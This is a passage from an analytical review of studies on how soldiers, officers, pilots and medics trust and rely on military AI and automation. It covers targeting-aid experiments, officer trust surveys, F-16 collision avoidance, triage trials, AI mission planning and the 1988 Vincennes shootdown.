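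| Rejected | 30 (51%) | 304 (80%) |

On these assumptions, the cadets did better with both kinds of advice. The figures for right advice are sensitive to chance, though. With twenty more of the cadets' rounds among those with right advice, the share they rejected would fall to about a quarter. First answers may also have been less accurate with a time limit than in practice. The published figures are not enough to settle whether cadets are as averse to AI advice as civilians, but the researchers could settle it by counting only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer.

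### How much credit training deserves

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI help explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and of working with machines, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment cannot prove this explanation.

The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works because identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. The first argument may hold for recognising a wing shape, but it has little bearing on how people react to AI advice. Chatbots became widespread between the two surveys, and someone who has caught one making a mistake may be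 warier of the next machine. Civilians in 2025 might also have followed wrong advice less often than those in 2022.

The groups differed in other ways too. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy, West Point. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. Among the cadets, 59 percent had studied science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the civilians. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets who received the email completed the experiment. Cadets may also have tried harder at a military task.

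The evidence that AI education in particular protects people from following wrong advice is weak. When Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group people belonged to, those with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The analysis used only 870 trials and could have missed a modest effect. But controlling for AI background did not remove much of the gap between cadets and civilians, as it should have if the cadets' knowledge of AI had protected them.

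It is also unclear whether the cadets knew enough about AI to be past the stage of overconfidence. Kahn and colleagues place them further along the Dunning-Kruger curve than the civilians, towards good calibration. In the civilian study, reliance peaked at a background score of about 0.22 based on simple averages, well below the cadets' average of 0.41. But the peak calculated from the statistical model's coefficients is about 0.42, which would put a typical cadet at the point of greatest reliance. The two studies also weighted the parts of the score slightly differently, which makes the cadets' position harder to judge.

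Researchers could test the effect of training more fairly by randomly assigning some cadets to take an AI course in the autumn and the rest in the spring, then giving everyone the aircraft task between the two courses. Both groups would have passed the same selection process and been exposed to the same AI news that year. Kahn and colleagues also want to test non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, who may have had no comparable teaching.

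### Israeli personnel and proposed strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, concerns the approval of a strike, a later step in a decision to attack than identifying an aircraft. According to the study's abstract in the Schneier on Security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI decision aid that armed forces use for targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

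University of Haifa researchers asked whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable (*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap.

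Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap. A gap of two percentage points would make little difference to a targeting cell, but a gap of twenty would mean that commanders were rejecting a large share of the system's output.

Shereshevsky also reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias. The study shows that participants did not favour the machine over the human analyst, but people can be less willing to follow AI than humans and still follow it too often. For example, if an AI system and a human analyst each propose 100 strikes, 60 of them justified, officers who approve 80 of the analyst's proposals and 70 of the AI's prefer the human source but still approve at least ten unjustified strikes on the AI's advice. To measure automation bias in the usual sense, researchers would need to include clearly wrong proposals and count how many of them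 participants approved.

People may trust AI just as much when more lives are at risk, even though the gap is larger at high collateral damage. Under the threshold *R*/(*G* + *R*), an officer needs to be surer of the target when a mistake would do more harm. An officer who thinks the analyst is right 85 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent would act on advice from either if the threshold were below 80 percent, but only on the analyst's if it were between 80 and 85 percent.

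| Cost of a wrong strike | Chance needed | Analyst (85%) | AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain from a right one | 50% | Approve | Approve |
| Five times the gain | 83% | Approve | Reject |

The officer's trust in each source is the same in both rows, but the officer prefers the human analyst only when the stakes are high. Whether this preference is algorithm aversion depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is less accurate than the analyst, rejecting its proposal is good calibration. Researchers could test for aversion by asking participants, before they see the expected harm, how likely each source is to be right.

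The effect of extra detail also has more than one possible explanation. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. Seeing the evidence may have made them trust the AI more, or they may have judged the evidence for themselves and stopped caring where it came from. Either would close the gap. The abstract describes the result as more thoughtful evaluation. That would be an improvement if the detail also helped people reject wrong proposals, but in many of the earlier experiments, explanations mainly led people to accept more advice.

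Approving a strike also depends on more than trust. The same comment lists vengefulness towards the enemy, being male and conservative politics as factors associated with higher approval rates. A vengeful officer may approve a target proposed by a system they distrust because they want the strike to happen. Comparing approval rates for AI and human proposals removes some of this influence, but the overall approval rate is a poor measure of trust in either source.

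Even a strong preference for human sources might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the traditional targets and half of the AI system's, they would approve 90 strikes a year without the AI and more than 9,000 with it. He presents this concern about scale as theoretical and cautions that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

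### Australian trainees at a simulated weapon

In an Australian experiment, the AI gave no opinion on whether to attack. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The trainees played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared, and the trainee could shoot by clicking a mouse or let the clip run to the end. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

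In one set of clips, the stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, the stranger carried a gun or a phone past a friendly soldier. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, which draws a box around an object and names it. The labels were wrong in some of these clips. Dobos and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it followed the orders and the laws of war, so the trainees were supposed to shoot when the stranger posed a threat and hold fire when he or she held a camera or phone.

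Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI usually assume people will pay attention to it.

What the trainees saw was not always enough, however. If the published estimates come from a standard logistic model, they imply roughly these rates of correct decisions, averaged over the different labels:

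| | Sharper video | Less sharp video |
|---|---|---|
| Cabin, rifle: shot | 93% | 82% |
| Cabin, camera: held fire | 29% | 14% |
| Walking past, gun: shot | 96% | 98% |
| Walking past, phone: held fire | 94% | 87% |

In the second set of clips, the trainees were nearly always right, so correct labels could hardly have helped. In the cabin clips, most of them apparently shot the stranger who came out with a camera. These figures suggest that the right decision there was far from obvious, although Dobos and colleagues describe the right decision in their scenarios as obvious. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes, so it is more surprising that the trainees took so little notice of the labels.

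The trainees may have fired before they read the label, or looked only at the figure in the crosshair. The labels also did not give them enough information to decide whether to fire. A label that identifies a rifle does not show whether the person holding it means to fire, and an unarmed stranger who walks towards soldiers in hostile territory may still look threatening. Recording when each trainee fired and where they were looking would show whether they saw the label in time to use it.

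Dobos and colleagues offer another explanation. They had told the trainees the labels could be wrong, so some trainees may have decided to ignore them all. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar machine, even if they think the machine is probably right.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of the labels. For the sharper cabin clips, the published standard errors are roughly compatible with anything from correct labels more than doubling the odds of a right decision, compared with incorrect labels, to correct labels reducing those odds by more than 40 percent. In the clips with a camera, that is between about 18 percentage points more correct decisions and about 12 fewer. This range is too wide for an army to safely conclude that labels make no difference to its gunners.

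### Why the results differ

The experiments gave people different kinds of advice and different ways to check it.

| | Decision | AI's contribution | Could participants check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Identification, after a first answer | Yes, in the easier rounds |
| Kahn and colleagues | Friendly or enemy aircraft | Identification, after a first answer | Yes, in the easier rounds |
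| *Black Box Warfare* | Approve a strike or not | Targeting recommendation | More easily with extra detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire | Labels on objects in a video | Yes, by looking |

The experiments also measured reliance differently, and in each one a participant could look unresponsive to AI for reasons unrelated to distrust. A cadet who trusted the AI and already agreed with it did not switch. An Israeli officer who trusted the AI might still reject a strike because it would kill too many civilians. An Australian trainee might read a label, believe it, and make the same decision as before.

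Only the experiments that compared AI advice with human advice can show aversion to algorithms in particular, and their results differ. The cadets switched about as often after AI advice as after human advice, whereas the Israeli personnel preferred the human source. A plausible explanation is the difference in stakes. The cadets read nothing about who would die if they were wrong, and the Israeli personnel preferred the human source most strongly when a strike would do the most collateral damage. But the Israeli participants also belonged to a force whose use of AI targeting had caused public controversy, which could have made them more cautious about AI proposals. Giving US cadets the Israeli scenarios, with low and high expected harm, would help show which explanation is right.

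Whether people can see the evidence for themselves probably matters too. The trainees could see the stranger on screen throughout and appeared to ignore the labels. An officer who receives a strike proposal without its underlying data has little to judge it by except the reputation of its source. When the Israeli participants also had the data, they could judge the proposal itself, and its source stopped mattering. If this is right, operators will care most about whether advice comes from AI when they are least able to check it.

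The experiments also differed in their warnings. All the Australian trainees knew that the labels could be wrong, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done without the warning. At West Point, the description of the testing varied at random, and the cadets switched about half as often when told that testing was still under way. Even a mild caution can therefore have a large effect on some military users. Whether it helps depends on whether they respond by checking the advice or by ignoring it. Dobos and colleagues could test how users respond by warning only half of a new group.

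In all these experiments, mistakes harmed nobody, so participants had less reason to check the AI's proposals and may have been careless. They may also have been more cautious about approving strikes, because refusing one had no consequences. An officer in combat who rejects a correct target may see its rockets hit a town the next day, and may have to explain the refusal to a commander. Laboratory participants may therefore seem more averse to AI than they would be in war.

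The experiments were also short. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, and the Australian clips totalled about four minutes. The seven-second and ten-second limits in the aircraft task created time pressure, but not the workload of handling proposals for a whole shift. Daly's busy participants were more willing to accept recommendations they had reason to doubt, and reluctance to follow AI in a quiet experiment may likewise disappear when many proposals are waiting. This could help reconcile the Israeli results with one officer's account of checking a Lavender target in about 20 seconds, described in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), although Israel disputes the investigation that reported it.

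The replica targeting aid would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give some officers five proposals an hour and others fifty, include some that the underlying data clearly contradicted, and vary whether each proposal came from AI or a human analyst. If the busy officers approved more of the wrong proposals from both sources, the cause would be lack of time. If the increase was greater for the AI's proposals, the heavy workload would have turned aversion to AI advice into automation bias.

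## Surveys, interviews and trials with service members

The experiments with targeting advice lasted minutes and used machines that participants would never see again. Armed forces also need to know what kinds of AI their officers would accept, whether pilots trust a system after months of flying with it, and how crews respond to prototypes in exercises. Surveys, interviews and trials answer these questions better than short experiments do, but they usually provide weaker evidence of whether people relied on a machine when they should have.

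### How a conjoint experiment works

When researchers ask officers whether they would trust military AI, one officer may picture a drone that fires on its own and another a program that sorts reports. A conjoint experiment reduces this ambiguity by specifying the system's attributes, such as its purpose and precision. The researcher sets each attribute at random and asks people to rate many combinations.

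Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used this method in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who may go on to become generals and admirals. Nearly a hundred officers gave usable answers, as he had reported earlier in *Trust but verify*. They read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer then rated nine versions of the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. He varied nine attributes:

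- the platform (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protection
- the precision, from moderate to maximum
- the autonomy (manual, shared between human and machine, or full)
- how many civilians it killed
- how many friendly soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it (nobody, the United States or an international body)
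- which other country used it, such as China or France.

Because each attribute was randomized independently, the highly precise systems had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and regulation as the less precise ones. Officers gave systems with maximum precision an average trust score of 0.70, and those with moderate precision 0.59. Apart from random variation, the 0.11 difference is therefore due to precision. Lushenko calculated the effects of the other attributes in the same way.

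The method can also reveal preferences that people would not admit to or do not know they have. An officer may say that civilian deaths matter more than anything else, but the ratings show how much trust falls as those deaths increase. The ratings were also fairly consistent. Lushenko showed officers the same scenario before and after the nine versions, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time.

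### What moved the officers' trust

The table shows some of the largest effects. On this scale, 0.25 equals one point on the original five-point rating.

| Attribute | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | Fewest (0–2) to most | −0.31 |
| Precision | Moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | None to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | Shared control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
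| Purpose | Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium to high | +0.05 |

The platform made no meaningful difference to trust, and neither did the other country using the technology, even when it was China or Russia.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust, but they ranged from two at most to hundreds or more, while even the least precise system was moderately precise. A system that usually hit the wrong target might have reduced trust much further, so the result does not prove that officers care three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision.

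Some of that effect may also reflect disapproval. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But the officers were told how many civilians each system would kill, so an officer who gave one a low score may have expected it to work as described and objected to the result. One officer distrusted any system that could kill one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many US soldiers as it killed civilians. This officer was judging whether the system was worth using. Asking officers separately how likely each system was to work as described and whether the army should use it would distinguish trust from approval.

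The officers' scores suggest conditional acceptance, although Lushenko describes them as sceptical. They gave even fully autonomous systems an average score of 0.59, above the midpoint of the scale, and gave systems that killed the most civilians 0.47, just below it. They trusted manual systems less than those with shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. They were particularly wary of fully autonomous systems that carried out strikes, and one officer wanted precision above 95 percent if no human could be held accountable.

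Lushenko also emphasises international regulation, but his results support regulation of any kind just as well. Average trust was 0.67 with international regulation and 0.66 with US regulation, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lushenko also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but what they show about these is less clear. The scenario described an army using a new technology in a war, and *Trust but verify* had described the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers probably weigh similar considerations at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree could repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. Until someone does, the results are more convincing for battlefield systems. Lushenko also acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce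 the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly five hundred cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future US officers at universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the war college officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

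This difference could matter because senior officers help choose systems that junior officers will operate. A colonel might approve a targeting aid assuming that its users will take its errors equally seriously, but a lieutenant might accept the same errors for the sake of success. However, cadets and colonels differ in age, combat experience and responsibility, so the survey cannot show whether today's cadets will become more cautious as they gain rank.

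Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They were interested in "minotaur warfare", in which an AI system directs human soldiers in battle, unlike the more familiar "centaur warfare", in which the human is in charge. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust minotaur warfare about as much as they currently trust AI for strategic decisions.

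Whether such training would be a good idea depends on how well the AI commands. Sparrow warned in the podcast against deferring to cadets on the grounds that they grew up with digital technology. People with long experience may learn that their early fears were exaggerated, but they may also become not critical enough. Adam Henschke, another philosopher, added that we cannot judge from a generation's attitudes whether a system deserves its trust. An army would have to test the system to find out.

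### Support without trust

Officers can also support a system they do not trust. In another experiment at the war colleges, described in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four groups read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a description that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

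Compared with this last group, officers who read about AI making strategic decisions under machine oversight reported 18.8 percent less trust and 18.3 percent less support. Those who read about strategic decisions under human oversight reported 10.5 percent less trust. But officers who read about tactical AI under machine oversight, which is minotaur warfare, supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

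Lushenko calls this a misalignment of attitudes and suggests that officers feel obliged to accept the kind of warfare their leaders are planning for. This is plausible, but officers could also reasonably hold both attitudes. An officer might think an AI system would make the right tactical decision 60 percent of the time, and a human staff 40 percent because the staff would be too slow. That officer could have little trust in the AI and still prefer it. Asking officers how well they expect humans to do the same job would help show how many of them reason this way.

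Officers who thought that other countries' use of AI meant the United States had to adopt it also tended to trust it more. But in the conjoint experiment, learning that China or Russia used a system did not change trust in it. The two results are compatible, because enthusiasm for AI could lead someone both to trust it and to believe that their country must have it. The correlation therefore does not show that warnings about an arms race would make officers trust AI.

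### What stated trust can predict

Surveys like Lushenko's may help predict which proposals officers will question and what assurances they will want. For example, officers will probably resist a fully autonomous strike system more than software for intelligence collection. Such predictions are useful because senior officers influence how their services test new systems and train people to use them.

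Stated trust is much less useful for predicting whether an operator will check a particular target. The West Point cadets had about the same general trust in AI as civilians but changed their answers about half as often after advice from an AI. Workload can also change what people do without changing their trust, as it did in Daly's simulated air battle.

Lushenko suggests that aligning military policy with officers' attitudes could increase trust. This would help if officers were rejecting good systems, but more trust is not always better. In the survey, international regulation raised trust by 0.09 while precision and the other attributes stayed the same on average. If officers responded similarly outside the survey, announcing new rules could make them more willing to use a classifier that was no more accurate than before.

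Researchers could test what stated trust predicts by surveying a unit before it receives a new system and recording how its members use the system over the following year. If the members with the lowest trust scores rejected more correct advice, their distrust would have practical consequences. But if workload and orders explained nearly all the differences in use, researchers would have learned little about reliance from the survey.

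### A system that takes control of the aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) lets researchers study pilots who trust a machine with their lives. Collisions with the ground are the leading cause of F-16 losses, according to *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*. The US Air Force introduced the system for routine use in its F-16s in 2014. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb.

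Auto-GCAS needs this authority because a warning is useless to a pilot who has passed out during a hard turn. But fighter pilots still have good reason to worry about the system, because they sometimes dive and fly low on purpose, and if it took the controls at the wrong moment, it could ruin an attack or endanger the aircraft.

Researchers began studying trust in Auto-GCAS before most pilots had used it. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) examined its development and how culture, organisation and the machine's abilities influenced trust. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016), a case study of test pilots, found that trust depended partly on avoiding nuisance activations, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Trust also depended on whether the escape manoeuvre resembled what a pilot would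 do, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

Nuisance activations are particularly damaging because real emergencies are rare. If one flight in 50,000 would end in a collision without the system, and the system takes over needlessly once in every 500 flights, it would interrupt pilots a hundred times for every aircraft it saved. A pilot who flew 2,000 times in a career could expect about four needless takeovers but would have only a 4 percent chance of being saved. Even a pilot who knew the system was worth having might come to resent it.

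Reducing nuisance activations to one in 50,000 flights would remove most of this irritation, but most pilots would then never see the system take over. They would have to base their trust on training and other pilots' stories, so a good demonstration is especially important for such a system.

Reported saves provide such stories. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first F-16 that Auto-GCAS was credited with saving was flying over Syria. *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the system had been credited with saving four lives by September 2016. One of the four was a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard. He later visited the engineers and test pilots who developed the system. The Air Force released the cockpit footage, so other pilots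 could see how close he had come to hitting the ground.

These saves give pilots unusually clear feedback. If an aircraft is diving towards the ground and its pilot does not respond, it would almost certainly have crashed without the system. By contrast, an analyst who follows a target classifier's advice may never learn whether it was right. However, saves alone do not show how reliable Auto-GCAS is. To calibrate their trust, pilots also need to know about any crashes it failed to prevent and any times it took over needlessly.

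### Pilots' experience in service

Researchers surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots shortly after the Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) tested their answers against a technology acceptance model, in which people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Pilots who found Auto-GCAS useful were much more likely to report using it. How easy they found it to use was moderately related to how useful they found it.

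The finding makes sense for a system that needs hardly any attention until an emergency. Pilots rely on Auto-GCAS largely by leaving it ready to act, so ease of use may matter less than it would for a planning tool that operators consult all day. But the pilots were surveyed only once, so the results cannot establish cause and effect. Pilots may use the system because they find it useful, or they may appreciate it more after flying with it.

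Interviews can give a fuller account of how opinions develop. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. The interviews were semistructured, meaning that the researchers prepared the topics but let pilots raise other concerns. In this kind of interview, a pilot can explain that one strange activation made them lose trust, whereas a questionnaire might record only a lower score.

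Together, these studies followed Auto-GCAS from development into service, which is rare in research on trust in military machines. Most laboratory participants use a machine for a few hours at most and face no danger if it fails. F-16 pilots fly with Auto-GCAS as part of their job, hear from colleagues about its successes and failures, and could die if it does not work.

These studies did not track the same people's trust over time. The early work involved test pilots, who helped develop the system and knew far more about it than most operational pilots. If operational pilots later reported less trust, it might be because they understood the system less well, and if they reported more, it might be because they had heard about the saves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same pilots repeatedly and note what each had experienced or heard since the previous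 interview.

They could also look for signs of overtrust. A pilot who counts on Auto-GCAS might fly closer to the ground or pull out of dives later. Comparing flight records from similar missions before and after its introduction could reveal such a change. Favourable questionnaire answers would not show whether the system had made pilots less careful.

### From collision avoidance to combat

Trust in Auto-GCAS may not carry over to an AI system that fights. Auto-GCAS takes over for a few seconds to do something every pilot wants. An AI that flies a whole dogfight, like the kind pursued by the US defence research agency DARPA in its Air Combat Evolution programme, must make many decisions a good pilot might dispute. A sharp turn could be a clever attack or a mistake, and the pilot might not find out which until it was too late to intervene.

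In a later study, Lyons and colleagues had fighter pilots work with several drones, one of them unreliable. According to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, the unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, but bad experiences with it did not make them think worse of the others. If good experiences with one system also don't change pilots' views of others, years of safe flying with Auto-GCAS may do little to make them trust a drone wingman. Lyons cautions that other researchers need to repeat the study.

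Pilots also reported less workload with drones they trusted more. They may have monitored those drones less, which would be safe only if the drones were reliable. So the correlation alone does not show that raising trust is a good way to reduce pilots' workload.

### Medics who delegate to an unseen AI

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested whether medics would delegate life-and-death decisions to a machine whose priorities matched theirs. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the trials, which took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton and used methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme.

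The trials concerned triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too many casualties to treat at once. The researchers chose scenarios with no correct answer. A medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and the attacker's victim, or between two people with similar injuries, one of whom had a military background similar to the medic's. Some people give more weight to how long a patient might live, others to likely quality of life.

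Participants first made such decisions on a computer and in virtual reality, so the researchers could work out each participant's priorities. AI then imitated the reasoning of a lead medic whose priorities matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed the "medic's" decisions and said whether they would trust this person enough to delegate to them. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI system.

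Dstl's announcement describes the design but gives no results, so it does not show whether shared priorities made people more willing to delegate. If they did, a dislike of machines could hardly explain why participants rejected one "medic" and accepted another, because they did not know AI was involved. For the same reason, the trial would not show how medics would treat a system they knew to be AI.

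Suppose the participants delegated to "medics" with matching priorities 70 percent of the time and to those with conflicting priorities 40 percent of the time. If they had known that both were AI, the rates might have fallen to 50 and 20 percent. People would then be less willing to delegate to a machine, but matching priorities would still raise delegation by 30 percentage points. Alternatively, both rates might have been 40 percent, in which case matching priorities would make no difference once people knew they were delegating to an AI. Telling half the participants at the start that the "medics" were AI would distinguish these possibilities.

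A medic may also share an AI system's priorities but have reason to doubt its competence. The system might be designed to treat the most seriously injured patient first but fail to recognise internal bleeding. Researchers cannot count such errors in scenarios with no correct answer, so they would need cases with clear medical answers to find out whether people delegate too much. The best test would include cases in which the AI's priorities match the medic's but it makes an obvious medical mistake.

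Matching an AI system to an individual's priorities could be undesirable. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit might trust one that does the same, but the army might not want either to favour them. Dstl hopes that if medics can delegate confidently, they will treat large numbers of casualties more quickly, guided by an experienced colleague's principles. The choice of that colleague would then affect many more patients than one medic could treat.

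### Faster plans and claims of growing trust

The US Air Force's DASH 3 experiment tested AI systems that propose military courses of action, such as a bomber's route to a target with the refuelling, surveillance and cyber support it would need. The Air Force's own account was carried by DVIDS, the US military's media distribution service. DASH 3 was the third event of the 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six industry teams and one Air Force team worked with US, British and Canadian operators in Las Vegas.

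Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, said the machines produced recommendations up to 90 percent faster than traditional methods, and that the best machine solutions were 97 percent viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met this standard.

The figures for speed are slightly inconsistent. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves almost two minutes, but Ohlund also said that the machines took less than one, a cut of about 95 percent. The machines were evidently much faster, but the two statements may describe different tasks or systems.

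The comparison of quality is harder to judge because it sets the best machine result against typical human performance. If seven systems produced viable plans 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 97 percent of the time, the average would be 76 percent. That would still be far better than 48 percent, but an air force could not expect 97 percent from whichever system it bought.

Ohlund did not say who judged the plans, how many plans they judged, or whether they knew which ones came from machines. Judges who knew might have favoured the technology they were there to develop, or been unusually strict with it. Experienced planners could instead score a mix of human and machine plans without knowing which were which. At least two planners should score each plan, to show how often they disagree.

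The exercise also simplified some of the conditions planners face. Its software did not fully include the weather, so staff announced effects such as delays and airfield closures by hand. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant outputs from AI. This is encouraging, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs they checked. If they had checked 100, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 percent.

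Figures for speed and viability describe the plans rather than the operators' attitude to them, so even perfect figures would not measure trust. To measure calibration, researchers would need to know which plans the operators accepted and whether those plans were good.

The Air Force's evidence about trust consists mainly of participants' comments. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said she was sceptical at first but came to trust the system more as she used it. She described some of its plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her remark suggests that she relied on the system sensibly and within limits, but a comment from one officer, quoted by her own service, cannot show how most of the operators felt. The remark also suggests that people still had to finish some of the plans, which would add time to the minute the machine took.

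Operators also need time to check the machine's plans. If an operator takes five minutes to check a plan that the machine produced in one, the whole process takes six minutes instead of 19. But if the machine proposes ten plans and the operator checks them all, the checking alone takes 50 minutes. Ohlund values having many options, so operators could end up mainly reviewing plans instead of making them, with no reduction in workload.

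*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a centre that the US Defense Department set up in 2023 to measure calibrated trust, with an emphasis on how people and autonomous systems interact. Future DASH events could measure calibrated trust by hiding known faults in some of the machine's plans, such as a bomber without enough fuel to return or a tanker due in two places at once. Researchers could then count how many faulty plans operators approved and how many good ones they rejected, first with one plan to review and then with ten in the same amount of time.

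## Case reports from combat

A case report from combat can show that something happens in war, such as a crew misreading accurate data under fire. Laboratory experiments cannot fully reproduce these conditions, because volunteers know that nobody will die. Investigators rarely study the many times crews used the same system without incident, so case reports don't show how often such events happen. They also don't show what would have happened with a calmer crew or a clearer display, because each event occurs only once.

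Aegis and Patriot, the air-defence systems in the older cases, applied rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. But their operators still had to judge within minutes how much to rely on a machine, as users of Lavender and Maven do now.

### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers, displays and weapon controls. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft. The civilian identification also appears in the 2026 paper on the West Point cadets. If these accounts are right, the crew rejected correct advice from a machine.

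The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this account. Aegis did record that the aircraft was climbing. It also recorded that the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, replied in Mode III, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, which still required human judgment. An operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders required this for all tracks from Iran. The crew therefore had accurate data that pointed towards an airliner, but Aegis gave no identification that they could have rejected.

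While *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that also served military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported a Mode II reply with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

He had read it on a separate device that queried transponders in a chosen area; Aegis itself recorded only Mode III. He had set the area over the airfield, and the area did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. He may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* presents this as what happened. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, called it plausible but wrote that nobody could verify the source.

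The mistaken identification then spread through the crew. Someone labelled the track "F-14" on the large screens. A sailor checked the flight schedule but found no match. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

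In the last minutes, several crew members came to believe the aircraft was diving towards the ship. The table compares Aegis data with their later testimony.

| Distance from the ship | Aegis data | Crew members' recollections |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 nautical miles | 9,000–10,000 feet, climbing | It began to descend between 25 and 20 miles |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | They heard that it had dropped 5,000–6,000 feet |
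| Around missile launch | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

Aegis recorded an altitude of 7,800 feet only after the missiles hit. Some crew members may therefore have remembered the falling wreckage as part of the approach. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reports of a descent began 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

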